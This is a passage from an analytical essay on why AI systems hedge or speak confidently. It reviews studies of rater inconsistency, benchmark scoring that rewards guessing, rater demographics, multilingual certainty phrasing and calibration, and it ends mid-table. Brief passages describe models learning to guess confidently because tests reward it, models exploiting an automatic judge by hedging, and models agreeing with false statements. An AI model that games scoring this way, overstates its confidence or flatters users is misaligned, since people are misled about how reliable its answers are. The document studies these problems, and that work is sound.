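Ghafouri and colleagues then classified 44 cases in which people had given clearly different ratings to identical text. They judged that in 25 of these (57%), the rater had no real opinion. This percentage applies only to ratings already known to be inconsistent, not to ratings in general. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many choices between a good answer and a bad one are probably stable.

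Random choices would weaken a bias against hedges. If half the raters in the Suez example chose at random and the rest favoured the plain version 60 to 40, the overall split would be 55 to 45. At β = 0.1, the assistant would then hedge in 12% of its answers instead of 1.7%. But raters without a settled opinion may not choose at random. If they fall back on whichever answer sounds more competent, they create a bias that few of them would defend on reflection. Inconsistent ratings did lean in one direction in the data Ghafouri and colleagues examined, where more inconsistent raters judged content less harmful, by about 13 points on average.

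Neither collection was designed to compare hedged and plain answers, so the size of this effect on hedging is unknown. Researchers could measure it fairly cheaply by showing raters the same pair of answers twice, some weeks apart. Someone who follows a norm of trustworthiness should usually make the same choice both times. But consistent choices would not prove that raters were choosing based on trust. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Raters who read it as "informative" might consistently choose the plain answer while trusting the hedged one more.

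### When silence scores nothing

The main alternative to the explanation based on raters is that developers score tests in a way that rewards guessing. When only right answers earn a point, a guess at 20% confidence earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Under the one-point penalty for errors described earlier, the same guess averages 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points, so "I don't know" scores higher.

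Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests of language models and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while one, WildBench, gave partial credit. Some of the tests use a language model as the grader, which may occasionally accept a plausible wrong answer and so reward guessing even more. The scoring also discourages vague answers. In their example, a model could guess "September 30" or answer more cautiously with "sometime in autumn", which a grader looking for an exact date would mark wrong. A model can therefore lose the habit of giving a broader answer when it is unsure, as well as the habit of abstaining.

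Test scores influence assistants even when developers do not train on the tests, because developers use the scores to decide which methods to keep. Kalai and colleagues had each of four leading models answer 4,326 factual questions twice and abstain whenever it judged its two answers inconsistent. This reduced the number of wrong answers from every model, but it also reduced the number of right ones, because the models sometimes abstained on questions they would have got right. A team that ranked methods by accuracy would therefore reject a change that made its assistant more honest about what it did not know.

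This explanation doesn't depend on culture, and the same incentive affects people. Kalai and colleagues list exams that penalize wrong answers, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. Students who grow up with different scoring rules may well learn different guessing habits. If so, scoring could help explain differences between human populations too, though none of the research described so far has tested this.

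Engineers can also discourage hedges deliberately. In *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains models to describe images, the designers worried that a model could avoid errors by hedging everything. They allowed each caption hedges in proportion to its length and multiplied the reward by about 0.905 for each extra one, so five extra hedges reduced the reward to about 61% of its original value. They chose this penalty to stop models from exploiting an automatic judge, not to reflect any rater's idea of a credible speaker.

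The way tests are scored explains well why models fail to abstain, but not why the reward models tested by Fein and colleagues penalized hedging, because tests that check only the final answer ignore hedges. According to Kalai and colleagues, RLHF has also reduced some kinds of falsehood, including conspiracy theories, so its effects on honesty are mixed.

### What is left for culture to explain

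Scoring is enough to explain why assistants guess. Some of the difference between hedged and plain answers in preference data arises because hedged answers are wrong more often and raters miss errors in assertive ones. A cultural account only has to explain any penalty on a hedge that remains when the answer is the same and the rater knows whether it is correct. The experiments with reward models show a penalty on hedges when the answers are identical, but they cannot show whether well-informed people would apply it.

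Even a penalty from well-informed raters would support the cultural account only if it varied between groups of raters in line with each group's norms. None of the analyses in this section compares such groups, and most include little information about where the raters lived.

The preference for plain statements over boosters is more promising evidence of a cultural norm. A norm that competent people state facts without emphasis would predict this preference, while a general liking for confidence would not. Such a norm might belong to a culture, a profession or the written style of reference works. Comparing raters who share a language but come from different communities would help distinguish these possibilities.

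Reward models can learn to favour hedges if their training data favour them. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports a reward model trained on pairs in which the preferred answers happened to contain more hedges. The correlation between its preferences and the difference in hedges between the two answers rose from 0.07 to 0.26. The preferred answers were also longer, so hedges may not have caused the whole change. Still, the result suggests that reward models don't inherently penalise doubt, and that raters with a different norm could produce a different assistant.

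A small difference between groups' preferences could produce a large difference between the assistants trained on them. If one group chose plain answers 60% of the time and another 55%, assistants trained on their choices at β = 0.1 would hedge in 1.7% and 12% of answers, respectively. Researchers would need about 1,500 independent comparisons from each group to detect the difference in the groups' choices with reasonable reliability. The experiment by Filipović and colleagues had fewer than 30 people in each group.

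## Who supplies the feedback and who writes the rules

Raters can pass on a norm of trustworthiness because they hold it themselves or because a developer instructed them to apply it. To tell which, outsiders need to know who the raters are and what their instructions say. Developers have published little about either, and much of it is several years old.

The best-documented early raters worked on InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI describe hiring about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. More than 96% of the data was in English, but according to survey figures in *Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* (2024), only 17% of the contractors were American, while 22% were Filipino and 22% Bangladeshi.

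These figures fit poorly with the idea that assistants sound confident because Americans rated them, but a contractor's nationality may be a weak guide to the standard they apply. OpenAI chose its contractors with a screening test, trained them, gave them detailed instructions for each task and answered their questions in a shared chat room. A contractor in Manila was paid to recognize what OpenAI considered a good answer, which may differ from what people in Manila expect of a credible speaker.

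The contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. A second group, hired by OpenAI from the same companies without the screening test, agreed on about 77%, so the test doesn't explain the agreement. Ouyang and colleagues also divided their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of raters in those four groups with 72.4% accuracy, and of raters in the fifth with 69.6%. The raters' tastes evidently overlapped a great deal. Dividing the raters by nationality would better test whether cultural differences remained.

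Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same request. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs for the reward model to learn from, so one contractor's taste, such as a dislike of hedges, could affect many pairs from a single request.

### The raters who marked down hedges

The counts in which hedged texts lost slightly more often than plain ones came from four datasets: OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons and Summarize with Feedback, Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless, and a partly or wholly synthetic set. *Relying on the Unreliable* does not give the raters' countries for any of them.

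*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 21 of the people who compared summaries for OpenAI. Of those surveyed, 45% were American and 30% were Filipino. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) counts 115 raters for Anthropic's dataset, but 28 of them made most of the choices. All the comparisons in that dataset are in English.

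Americans were therefore the largest group of raters for at least one of the datasets. This doesn't show that Americans disliked the hedges, because *Relying on the Unreliable* combines the four datasets in its counts and has no information about individual raters. Even separate counts would be hard to interpret, because a hedge may be out of place in a summary of a text the rater can see but appropriate in an answer the rater can't check.

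Even less is known about the people who rate current assistants. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, by Xu, Santosh and Plank, cites an analysis by Chalkidis which found that the developers of major models virtually stopped reporting raters' backgrounds and training after 2022. The nationalities of a few dozen contractors from the early 2020s are a weak basis for conclusions about assistants in 2026.

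### Attempts to include more countries

Researchers have since built datasets with a wider range of raters. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk with 21 models. Participants rated each answer on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect". The British and American samples roughly matched the census by age, ethnicity and gender, and quotas spread the other participants across world regions.

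All the participants spoke English and found the work through Prolific, a website for paid research. The sample still leaned towards White, Western and educated people. Someone in Japan who regularly does paid tasks in English may have become used to English-language conventions, so differences between countries could be smaller in this group than in the general population.

Participants' regions seemed to affect which models they preferred. In the ranking of 21 models, one small Llama model fell seven places when Kirk and colleagues counted only participants in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven places when they counted only those in Africa. But rankings also varied a lot between random samples of 100 people, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

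PRISM also contains a little evidence about abstention. Answers with phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" received lower ratings, and outright refusals received even lower ones. These phrases are only loosely related to admitting ignorance, because an assistant can disclaim opinions while knowing all the relevant facts. The analysis combined participants from every country. Length, formatting, refusals and similar features together explained only 6% of the variation in ratings.

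A second project, *CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025), collected 3,490 questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture, on topics such as etiquette, proverbs and everyday customs. It recruited native speakers to rate models' answers in their own language for cultural appropriateness, on a scale of 1 to 10. Training on these ratings raised the average score of Gemma2-9B, a small model from Google, from 6.49 to 6.89 on the Chinese questions, from 5.33 to 5.84 on the Arabic ones and from 5.09 to 5.28 on the Japanese ones. Mistral-7B hardly improved in Chinese or Japanese.

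This supports the third link in the cultural claim, that training can pass on what a particular group of raters expects. It also shows that a few raters may be enough, since the main ones were two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese speakers. Additional raters largely agreed with them, but such a small group cannot represent a whole culture. Another limitation is that the raters judged whether an answer suited the culture, and an answer that does can be worded with any degree of confidence.

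### Fifteen thousand people and 21 models

The largest comparison between people's preferences and models' answers is about values. Zhang, Milli and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, had the polling company YouGov survey 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The samples were nationally representative by age, gender, education and region. Each participant read 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as for productivity tips or a catchy headline, and chose the best of four short answers to each. Indian participants read in Hindi or English, and the others in their national language.

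One of the four answers was Llama 3.3 70B's default response, and the researchers selected the other three to express different values. In most sets, the answers varied along one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, which emphasize religion, family and authority, to secular-rational values, which put less weight on them. The second runs from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasize tolerance, individual autonomy and a say in decisions.

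On the first dimension, a secular-rational answer scored 1, a balanced answer 0.5 and a traditional answer 0. A participant who chose two secular-rational answers, one balanced and one traditional would average 0.625. The second dimension worked the same way, with 1 for self-expression and 0 for survival.

The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 models and had another model, GPT-4o, compare each answer with the balanced one. In English, nearly every model's answers leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. People in all five countries varied much more. Their scores clustered around the balanced middle, but a substantial share fell into each of the four combinations of values.

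The study's best-known figure, that the models' English answers match only 41% of human preferences, comes from these scores. To calculate it, the researchers took the lowest model score on each of the two dimensions and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. If the lowest model scores were 0.55 and 0.60, for example, a person with 0.70 and 0.65 would count as matched, but a person with 0.70 and 0.50 would not.

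The figure does not mean that people would dislike 59% of the models' answers. Many scores lie near the middle, so many of the unmatched people may have fallen only slightly short of a match. The main analysis also leaves out every choice in which a participant preferred Llama's default answer. The researchers excluded these choices because the default would have tilted an otherwise even set of values, but this removes the cases in which an ordinary model's answer suited the participant best.

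The differences within countries are more informative about the cultural claim. Inglehart and Welzel's dimensions separate countries well on questions about God, abortion and national pride, but the five countries looked very similar on everyday requests to an assistant. Zhang, Milli and colleagues suspect the requests were too ordinary and apolitical to bring out national differences.

The survey measured values and did not ask how sure an answer should sound, so applying its results to hedging is an inference. If preferences about hedging follow the same pattern, an assistant could suit one group in every country and ignore another. Recruiting raters with different preferences within each country would then help more than adding raters from more countries.

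### When every candidate answer sounds alike

Raters can only choose from the answers they see. Zhang, Milli and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, while others would prefer secular comfort. If the model offers four secular replies, a religious rater has to choose one of them, and the preference data record a secular choice.

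Developers usually obtain candidate answers by running a model several times on the same request, with some randomness in its choice of words. The researchers checked how often at least one of four such answers expressed a given value. They then tried a simple alternative, asking one model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values".

| Sets of four with at least one answer expressing | Separate answers | Four varied answers |
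|---|---|---|
| Traditional values | 15% | 60% |
| Survival values | 30% | 53% |

More varied candidate answers made it possible to train models towards different preferences. The researchers used GPT-4o to simulate a rater who always preferred one of the four values, using requests from PRISM. Although PRISM's original answers came from 21 models, Llama models trained on them expressed the preferred value more than untrained ones only about half the time, as would happen by chance. With varied answers from a single model, the figure rose to around 70–90% for the methods that involve retraining.

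The same problem could arise with hedging. If a model hedges in a share *h* of its answers, and each answer is independent, the chance that a set of *n* answers gives raters a choice between hedged and unhedged wording is:

P(choice) = 1 − *h*ⁿ − (1 − *h*)ⁿ

| Answers with a hedge | Choice in a set of two | Choice in a set of four |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 88% |
| 10% | 18% | 34% |
| 1.7% | 3.3% | 6.6% |

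The last row uses the rate at which an assistant would hedge after the strong training described in the previous section. Ouyang and colleagues note that developers can repeat the cycle by collecting new comparisons on the latest model's answers. After one round that nearly eliminates hedges, raters in the next round would rarely see one, so even raters who like hedges would have little chance to bring them back. A norm could persist long after the people who introduced it had left. Developers could avoid this by asking for candidate answers that differ in how sure they sound.

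### One reward model for two norms

Variety among the answers does not help a minority if developers train a single reward model on everyone's choices, because the model learns to favour the majority's wording. Suppose 80% of raters belong to a group that chooses the plain version of an answer 70% of the time, and 20% belong to a group that chooses it 30% of the time. If everyone makes the same number of comparisons, the overall rate is:

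0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62

An assistant that always gave plain answers would match 62% of all choices, while separate assistants, each following its own group's majority, would match 70%. The overall loss is only 8 percentage points, but the match for the minority falls from 70% to 30%. PRISM contains a real example of the same effect. When Kirk and colleagues let only men choose the best model for their American sample, women and non-binary people tended to be worse off than when the whole sample chose.

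The combined figure also doesn't show that there are two groups, since a 62% preference for plain answers could equally come from a single population with a mild, uniform preference. Distinguishing the two cases requires records of who chose what, which PRISM publishes and Anthropic's older dataset does not. In two other preference datasets, raters disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and according to research cited by Xu, Santosh and Plank, fewer than a quarter of these disagreements were simple mistakes. Developers who keep only the majority's choice or the average score lose the disagreements that were not mistakes.

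### The missing comparison

There appears to be no public dataset in which raters from several countries choose between hedged and plain versions of the same answer. Guo, Naous and colleagues compare their dataset with 20 others on cultural topics, from food and festivals to stereotypes. Only three of the 21 contain human preferences, and none lists expressions of certainty as a topic.

Community Alignment, the dataset that Zhang, Milli and colleagues published with their survey, might be a partial substitute. It contains 233,319 choices by 3,603 raters in the same five countries, and 66% of the choices concern answers in languages other than English. About 5% of texts in the older datasets contained a hedge. At that rate, roughly 19% of sets of four answers would contain at least one hedged answer, leaving about 43,000 choices to analyse.

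Such an analysis could show whether hedged answers lose more often in one country than in another. It would not isolate the effect of hedging, because the four answers also differ in content and the researchers deliberately varied the values they express. Country and language would be hard to separate, since Italian and French raters mostly read answers in their own languages. Raters in each country could instead compare translated pairs of answers that differ only in a hedge, which would give a much clearer result.

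### What the rules say about doubt

Raters also follow instructions. During training, OpenAI asked the InstructGPT contractors to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness when these conflicted. In the final evaluation, it asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. A contractor who considered "I don't know" truthful but unhelpful would therefore have had reason, regardless of any cultural norm, to mark it down in the comparisons that trained the reward model.

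Contractors also answered eleven yes-or-no questions about each output, including whether it made up information, gave harmful advice or expressed an opinion. None was about whether the output sounded more certain than it should, so contractors had to rely on their own sense of how a credible answer sounds. That left more room for cultural norms to influence their judgments.

Developers have since published explicit rules on uncertainty. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, ranked the possible outcomes in its first version, of May 2024:

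1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic likewise asks the model to be calibrated and open about how confident it is. Confident guessing goes against both documents, so an assistant that still does it is departing from its developer's stated norm.

OpenAI's order closely resembles the one that all five reward models failed to follow in Fein and colleagues' tests. The result doesn't show how OpenAI's own reward models behave, but publishing a rule doesn't guarantee that the scores used in training will follow it.

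A ranking also leaves open how much worse each outcome is than the one above it, and this determines whether hedging is ever worthwhile. Suppose a developer awards 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, from best to worst. If an assistant has probability *p* of being right, the average scores are:

- confident answer: 4*p*
- hedged answer: 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*
- no answer: 2

A confident answer scores highest on average when the chance of being right is above 50%, and giving no answer scores highest when it is below 50%. A hedged answer is never the best choice, even though the points follow the published order. If a confident wrong answer loses 4 points instead of scoring 0, the average for a confident answer becomes 8*p* − 4, and hedging is the best choice between 50% and about 83%. Two developers could therefore adopt the same written rule and produce assistants with quite different habits, because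 the rule gives only the order and someone still has to choose the points.

### How AI graders apply the rules

Developers increasingly use AI models to apply written rules to pairs of answers. Zhang, Milli and colleagues, for example, built such a grader for their survey. GPT-4o receives a request, two answers and a definition of a value, and decides which answer expresses that value more strongly. It judges every pair twice, once in each order, because a grader may favour whichever answer comes first. If the two verdicts conflict, the researchers keep the one the model gave the higher probability. On answers that people had already labelled, the grader was right 80–91% of the time, depending on the language and the value. To grade how honestly answers express doubt, a developer would replace the definition with a rule about uncertainty.

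When a model applies the rule, the raters' own cultures have less direct influence and the people who wrote the rule have more. A short text written by employees of one company can affect millions of comparisons. But anyone can read and criticize a published rule, whereas the preferences of anonymous contractors are hidden in the data. People outside the company can also help write it. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) mentions Collective Constitutional AI, a project that drew principles from the public.

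Graders still have a lot of freedom when they follow rules, because the rules conflict. Buyl and colleagues imagine a tired user who asks an assistant for health advice. A grader that puts accuracy first may prefer a reply listing several possible illnesses. One that puts referral to experts first will prefer a reply that sends the user to a doctor. One most concerned with reducing anxiety may choose "You are healthy for sure!" Each principle is reasonable, and how the grader ranks them determines whether the user gets a hedged reply or a confident one.

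Anthropic's early method left part of this order to chance. According to a company explanation quoted by Buyl and colleagues, the model picked one principle at a time and did "not look at every principle every time". A principle about uncertainty would have affected only the comparisons for which the model picked it. Buyl and colleagues also found that GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ordered conflicting principles quite differently from the human raters in two safety datasets. Replacing human raters with AI graders therefore changes the judgements as well as lowering the cost.

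Reward models are uneven at judging which answers suit other cultures. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, tested whether reward models could pick the one culturally suitable answer out of four, across ten cultures. General language models acting as graders took seven of the top ten places, and the best chose correctly 76.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They did worse in languages with less text available.

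However, most of the reward models relied more on surface features, such as an explicit mention of a culture, than on the substance of the answer. Such a reward model might reward the words "I'm not certain" wherever they appear. An assistant trained with it would hedge often, but users would learn little from its hedges, much as with the polite formula of the Chinese court officials.

Assistants pick up cultural knowledge from the reward models that grade them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained the same starting model with 17 different reward models. Reward models that did better on the test of cultural knowledge tended to produce assistants that did better on separate questions about culture, and the correlation was strong. An assistant could plausibly learn a grader's expectations about doubt in the same way, but this experiment did not measure those expectations.

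### Whose norm is calibrated honesty?

Some would say that rules about calibration replace one culture's norm with another's. Scientists, statisticians and professional forecasters aim to state exactly as much confidence as the evidence supports, whoever is listening. The companies behind both documents are based in San Francisco and employ many people with this training. People elsewhere may be following different but sensible norms when they hedge a known fact out of courtesy or withhold news because a definite claim could bring trouble. On this view, an assistant that states its doubts to everyone in the same way has learned the norms of researchers.

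Others would reply that anyone who relies on advice needs to know how likely it is to be wrong. Suppose checking a date takes two minutes and acting on a wrong one wastes ten. Checking then saves time on average whenever the chance of an error exceeds 20%. This calculation is the same for users in Osaka and Chicago, and neither can make it if an assistant uses the same tone for answers that are 95% likely to be right and answers that are 60% likely to be right.

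PRISM partly supports this reply. Participants rated how important various qualities were in an AI model. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89 out of 100, with fairly little disagreement. Reflecting the participant's own values averaged 54, and opinions differed widely. But people who want factual answers may still dislike hearing about doubt, as the participants who preferred an overconfident financial adviser did.

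The two views conflict less if information about reliability is separated from its wording. The need to know how reliable an answer is seems general, but the words used to convey it depend on convention. OpenAI's ranking applies to the wording as well. It places a confident right answer above a hedged right one, so it treats a hedge as a defect whenever the answer is correct. This makes sense if hedges express only doubt. Where they also express courtesy, the same rule would push an assistant towards sounding blunt.

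A rule could avoid this by specifying the result and leaving the wording to local convention. It might require that users in each language check the assistant's unreliable answers more often than its reliable ones. To apply it, developers would have to observe what users in each language do with the answers, because neither a rater choosing between two texts nor an AI grader can tell them.

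## Tests of the same assistant in several languages

Asking one assistant the same questions in several languages shows whether its manner changes with the language. Rathi and colleagues did this with three models, then asked bilingual people which answers they would rely on.

### How sure the models sounded

Rathi and colleagues put 7,494 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, to OpenAI's GPT-4o and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. Models rarely comment on their own certainty unless asked, so each prompt began with ten solved examples, five followed by a comment expressing certainty, such as "It's definitely D", and five by a comment expressing doubt, such as "It might be B". The researchers asked each question with three sets of examples, making 22,482 requests per model in each language.

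Fluent speakers then rated GPT-4o's phrases from 1 to 7 for how certain they sounded. Phrases rated 1 or 2 counted as hedges, those rated 6 or 7 as boosters, and anything in between as moderate. Classifiers trained on these ratings sorted Llama's phrases.

| GPT-4o | Phrases used | Accuracy on all questions | Wrong among boosted answers | Requests that gave a usable phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
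| English | 42% boosters, 4% hedges | 81.0% | 11.3% | 29% |
| French | 9% hedges | 76.3% | 16.0% | 89% |
| German | 53% boosters | 77.8% | 15.4% | 55% |
| Japanese | 59% hedges | 77.1% | 14.9% | 77% |
| Mandarin | 80% boosters | 75.8% | 18% | 23% |

GPT-4o's phrasing broadly matched the human conventions described earlier, with more hedges in Japanese than in English and more boosters in German and Mandarin. If it had carried its English habits into other languages, it would have hedged in about 4% of its Japanese answers, but it hedged more often than that. Differences in skill don't explain the contrast between German and Japanese either, because GPT-4o was almost equally accurate in both languages but mostly used boosters in German and hedges in Japanese.

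### Which answers people relied on

For the second half of the study, Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 bilingual speakers of English and French, 45 of English and German, and 45 of English and Japanese. They left out Mandarin because the models produced too few hedges in it. Each participant saw 30 hard geography questions in each language, such as "What is the capital of Malawi?", with only the beginning of an AI's answer ("It is most likely…"). The city's name was missing, so participants had little except the phrase to help them decide whether to use the answer or look it up themselves later.

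Participants relied on 66.34% of boosted answers in English, 54.54% in French, 61.90% in German and 78.91% in Japanese. The Japanese speakers also relied more on hedged and moderate answers in Japanese than in English.

A high rate of reliance is harmless if the answers are right. Rathi and colleagues therefore multiplied it by the share of boosted answers that were wrong, and called the result the overreliance risk:

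risk = reliance on boosted answers × error rate among boosted answers

For GPT-4o, this gives:

- English: 66.34% × 11.26% = 7.47%
- Japanese: 78.91% × 14.85% = 11.72%

The risk in Japanese is almost 1.6 times the risk in English, and GPT-4o's lower accuracy in Japanese contributes more to the difference than Japanese readers' greater reliance on boosters. The Japanese figure would have been 8.9% if GPT-4o's boosted answers had been as accurate as in English, and 9.9% if Japanese readers had relied on boosters only as much as English readers did.

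The English reliance rate is an average over all three bilingual groups, so the two figures don't come from exactly the same people. The study used only five boosters per language, so one unusually convincing phrase could shift the result. The errors came from exam questions and the reliance from geography questions, so the product estimates what would happen if people treated both kinds of question alike.

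"Overreliance" is also a strong word for some of these results. GPT-4o's boosted answers were wrong less than 20% of the time in every language, which is below the error rate that made checking worthwhile in the earlier example of the two-minute check. Llama's error rates were far above that threshold, ranging from 36% to 77% in the four languages of the reliance study.

### Why more hedging did not protect Japanese readers

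GPT-4o hedged far more in Japanese than in English, which might make Japanese readers safer. The risk measure can't show such a benefit because it covers only answers that contain boosters. An assistant that used a booster in one answer out of a thousand could score the same as one that used them in every answer.

A fuller measure would include every kind of wording:

total risk = sum over all kinds of wording of (share of answers × reliance × error rate)

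In English, boosters contribute 42% × 7.47%, or about 3.1% of all answers with a usable phrase. In Japanese, 59% of these answers contained hedges, so boosters made up at most 41% and contributed at most 4.8%. If boosters made up less than about 27% of the Japanese answers, their contribution would be lower than in English. Wrong boosted answers may therefore mislead Japanese readers less often than the headline figures suggest.

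Readers also rely on some hedged answers, so total reliance depends partly on how they respond to hedges. Suppose readers of one language see hedges in 10% of answers and rely on 20% of those, while readers of another language see hedges in 60% of answers and rely on 60% of those. If both groups rely on 70% of unhedged answers, they rely on 65% and 64% of all answers, respectively. Overall reliance is nearly the same even though hedges are six times as common in the second language.

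A hedge that accompanies most answers, right or wrong, gives readers little information, so ignoring it can be sensible. GPT-4o was only slightly more accurate when it used boosters than when it used weaker phrases, and the Llama models showed no significant difference. Japanese readers who discounted the hedges probably lost little useful information. To protect them, a model would have to hedge more when it is likely to be wrong, rather than just more often overall.

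### What the prompts and raters contributed

The models had example phrases to draw on. In each language, ten people had each written five expressions of certainty and five of doubt, and the most frequent ones went into the examples. If Japanese speakers offered mild, everyday phrases as expressions of doubt, those may have been easy for the model to reuse. But GPT-4o hedged in only 4% of its usable English answers, even though the examples always contained equal numbers of certain and doubtful comments. It evidently did not copy the proportions, so its training probably influenced how often it hedged.

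Different people rated each language, which also affected the comparison. The three most frequent Japanese hedges were all versions of "I think", such as *X da to omou* ("I think it's X"), but the French and German equivalents, *je pense que c'est X* and *ich denke, dass es X ist*, were rated moderate. "Probably" was rated a hedge in German and moderate in French. Some of the difference between 59% and 4% may therefore reflect the norms Japanese and English speakers use to judge a phrase, rather than the model's norms.

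The three Mandarin raters agreed with each other least, scoring 0.26 on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Raters in the other languages scored 0.37 to 0.45. Across languages, raters disagreed most about whether a phrase was moderate or a booster, and the 80% booster figure for Mandarin depends on that distinction.

More importantly, GPT-4o often failed to produce a phrase in the requested format, and Rathi and colleagues dropped these failures. Only 23% of the Mandarin requests and 29% of the English ones gave a usable phrase. When all requests are counted, GPT-4o used boosters in roughly 29% of cases in German, 19% in Mandarin and 12% in English, which puts German ahead of Mandarin. The contrast between Japanese and English remains, with hedges in the responses to about 45% of all Japanese requests and 1% of English ones.

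These problems make the exact percentages unreliable but are unlikely to explain the whole contrast between Japanese and English. GPT-4o had probably learned that speakers of the two languages express certainty differently. The study can't show where GPT-4o learned this, because no base models were included. The Japanese base models that Chen and colleagues tested almost never used phrases such as "I don't know", so later training or the examples in the prompt may have led GPT-4o to hedge. There is less evidence that GPT-4o had learned when a credible speaker should express doubt, since its hedges were only weakly related to whether an answer was right.

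The models also date from 2024, so the percentages may not apply to later assistants. Rathi and colleagues collected most of GPT-4o's answers in September 2024 and the Mandarin ones in February 2025.

### How far skill explains the errors

The wording differed between languages that GPT-4o handled equally well, but the error rates among boosted answers seem to depend much more on how well a model handles the language. This is especially clear with the smaller Llama model.

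| Llama 3.1 8B | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong among all answers | 40.6% | 62.8% | 77.0% | 68.7% |
| Wrong among boosted answers | 38.0% | 62.7% | 76.8% | 69.6% |

The two rows are almost the same, so a booster carried practically no information in this model. The model's "overconfidence" in German is high only because it did so badly on the German questions, scoring slightly below the 25% expected from random guessing.

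Studies that measure confidence from a model's probabilities, which don't depend on phrasing, also show the influence of skill. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight families of models on exam questions in 15 languages, taking the probability a model gave its chosen option as its confidence. Llama 3's calibration error was 4.6% in English and averaged 23.1% in the other languages. The gap between English and the other languages was 5.5 points for the Chinese model Qwen2.5, which covered 29 languages, but only 1.6 points for its successor, Qwen3, which was trained on text in 119.

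Llama 3 was underconfident outside English, while Aya, a model built for multilingual use, was overconfident in every language. In Japanese, Aya's calibration error was 16.3%, much lower than Llama 3's 28.4% and also lower than Aya's own error in English. A norm attached to the Japanese language should have shifted both models' confidence in the same direction.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues also offer an explanation based on the predominance of English in training rather than on norms about credible speech. A model processes text through a series of layers, and researchers can measure its confidence at each one. In English, calibration improved through the last layer, but in most other languages it was best a few layers earlier and then worsened. The researchers suspect that training mostly in English adapts the final layers to English output and makes calibration worse in other languages.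 If so, collecting feedback in more languages could help even if raters everywhere shared the same norms.

*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent large comparison. It tested 25 of the 27 open models that led a ranking of "decision models" in November 2026. These models return a probability for each option instead of writing text, and other software uses these probabilities, for instance to block a harmful request. The study compared each of 14 languages, not including Japanese, with English on the same questions.

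On average, accuracy fell by 3.5 percentage points outside English, but confidence fell by only 1.8.

| Change from English, in points | Accuracy | Confidence | Growth in overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | −1.7 | −0.9 | 0.8 |
| Chinese | −2.2 | −1.0 | 1.2 |
| Thai | −5.0 | −2.4 | 2.7 |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | 3.5 |
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | 2.7 |
| Average of 13 languages | −3.5 | −1.8 | 1.6 |

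Overconfidence grew most in languages where the models lost a lot of accuracy. It grew least in a group of languages that included German and Chinese, the two in which GPT-4o used the most boosters. Speakers' liking for boosters therefore seems largely unrelated to how far a model's probabilities exceed its accuracy.

Suppose a program accepts a model's answer only above a certain level of confidence, and its developer chooses that level so that 95% of accepted answers are right in English. According to Du and colleagues, only 90% are right in Tamil at the same level, so the share of accepted answers that are wrong doubles. The loss of accuracy in Tamil depended heavily on the original model. All eight decision models built on Qwen3.8 lost between 13.6 and 17.8 points, and the other 17 lost between 2.9 and 5.7.

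Translation can also distort such comparisons. Du and colleagues tested 25 models on the same questions translated by people and by a language model, and the models did better on the language model's translation in all 23 comparisons. Some other tests had used machine translation from the start, and the models lost even more accuracy on those than on human translations. Rathi and colleagues used Google Translate for French, German and Mandarin but a hand-checked translation for Japanese, so the translations may explain some of the differences in accuracy in their study.

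Training an assistant can increase overconfidence even when it doesn't use raters' preferences. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports that training models to follow instructions made them overconfident, but no more accurate, in languages with little available text, even though the training did not include those languages. It therefore seems unlikely that the training taught the models those languages' speech norms.

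Models seem to state slightly lower confidence in languages other than English, just as the probabilities they assign are lower. In *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment* (2026), models judged how difficult texts were and rated their own confidence. Their average confidence was 0.81 for English texts and 0.77 for others. But the ratings rarely dropped below 7 on a scale from 1 to 9, even for Greek textbooks, whose difficulty the models judged poorly.

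### Agreeing with false statements

A model may also seem sure in one language because it tends to agree with any statement it is given. In *SWORD*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) took 500 facts from Wikidata, a public database, and made false versions of them, for example by replacing the subject with a random one. They then had models label each statement true or false in eight languages.

| Correct judgements | True statements | False statements (random subject) |
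|---|---|---|
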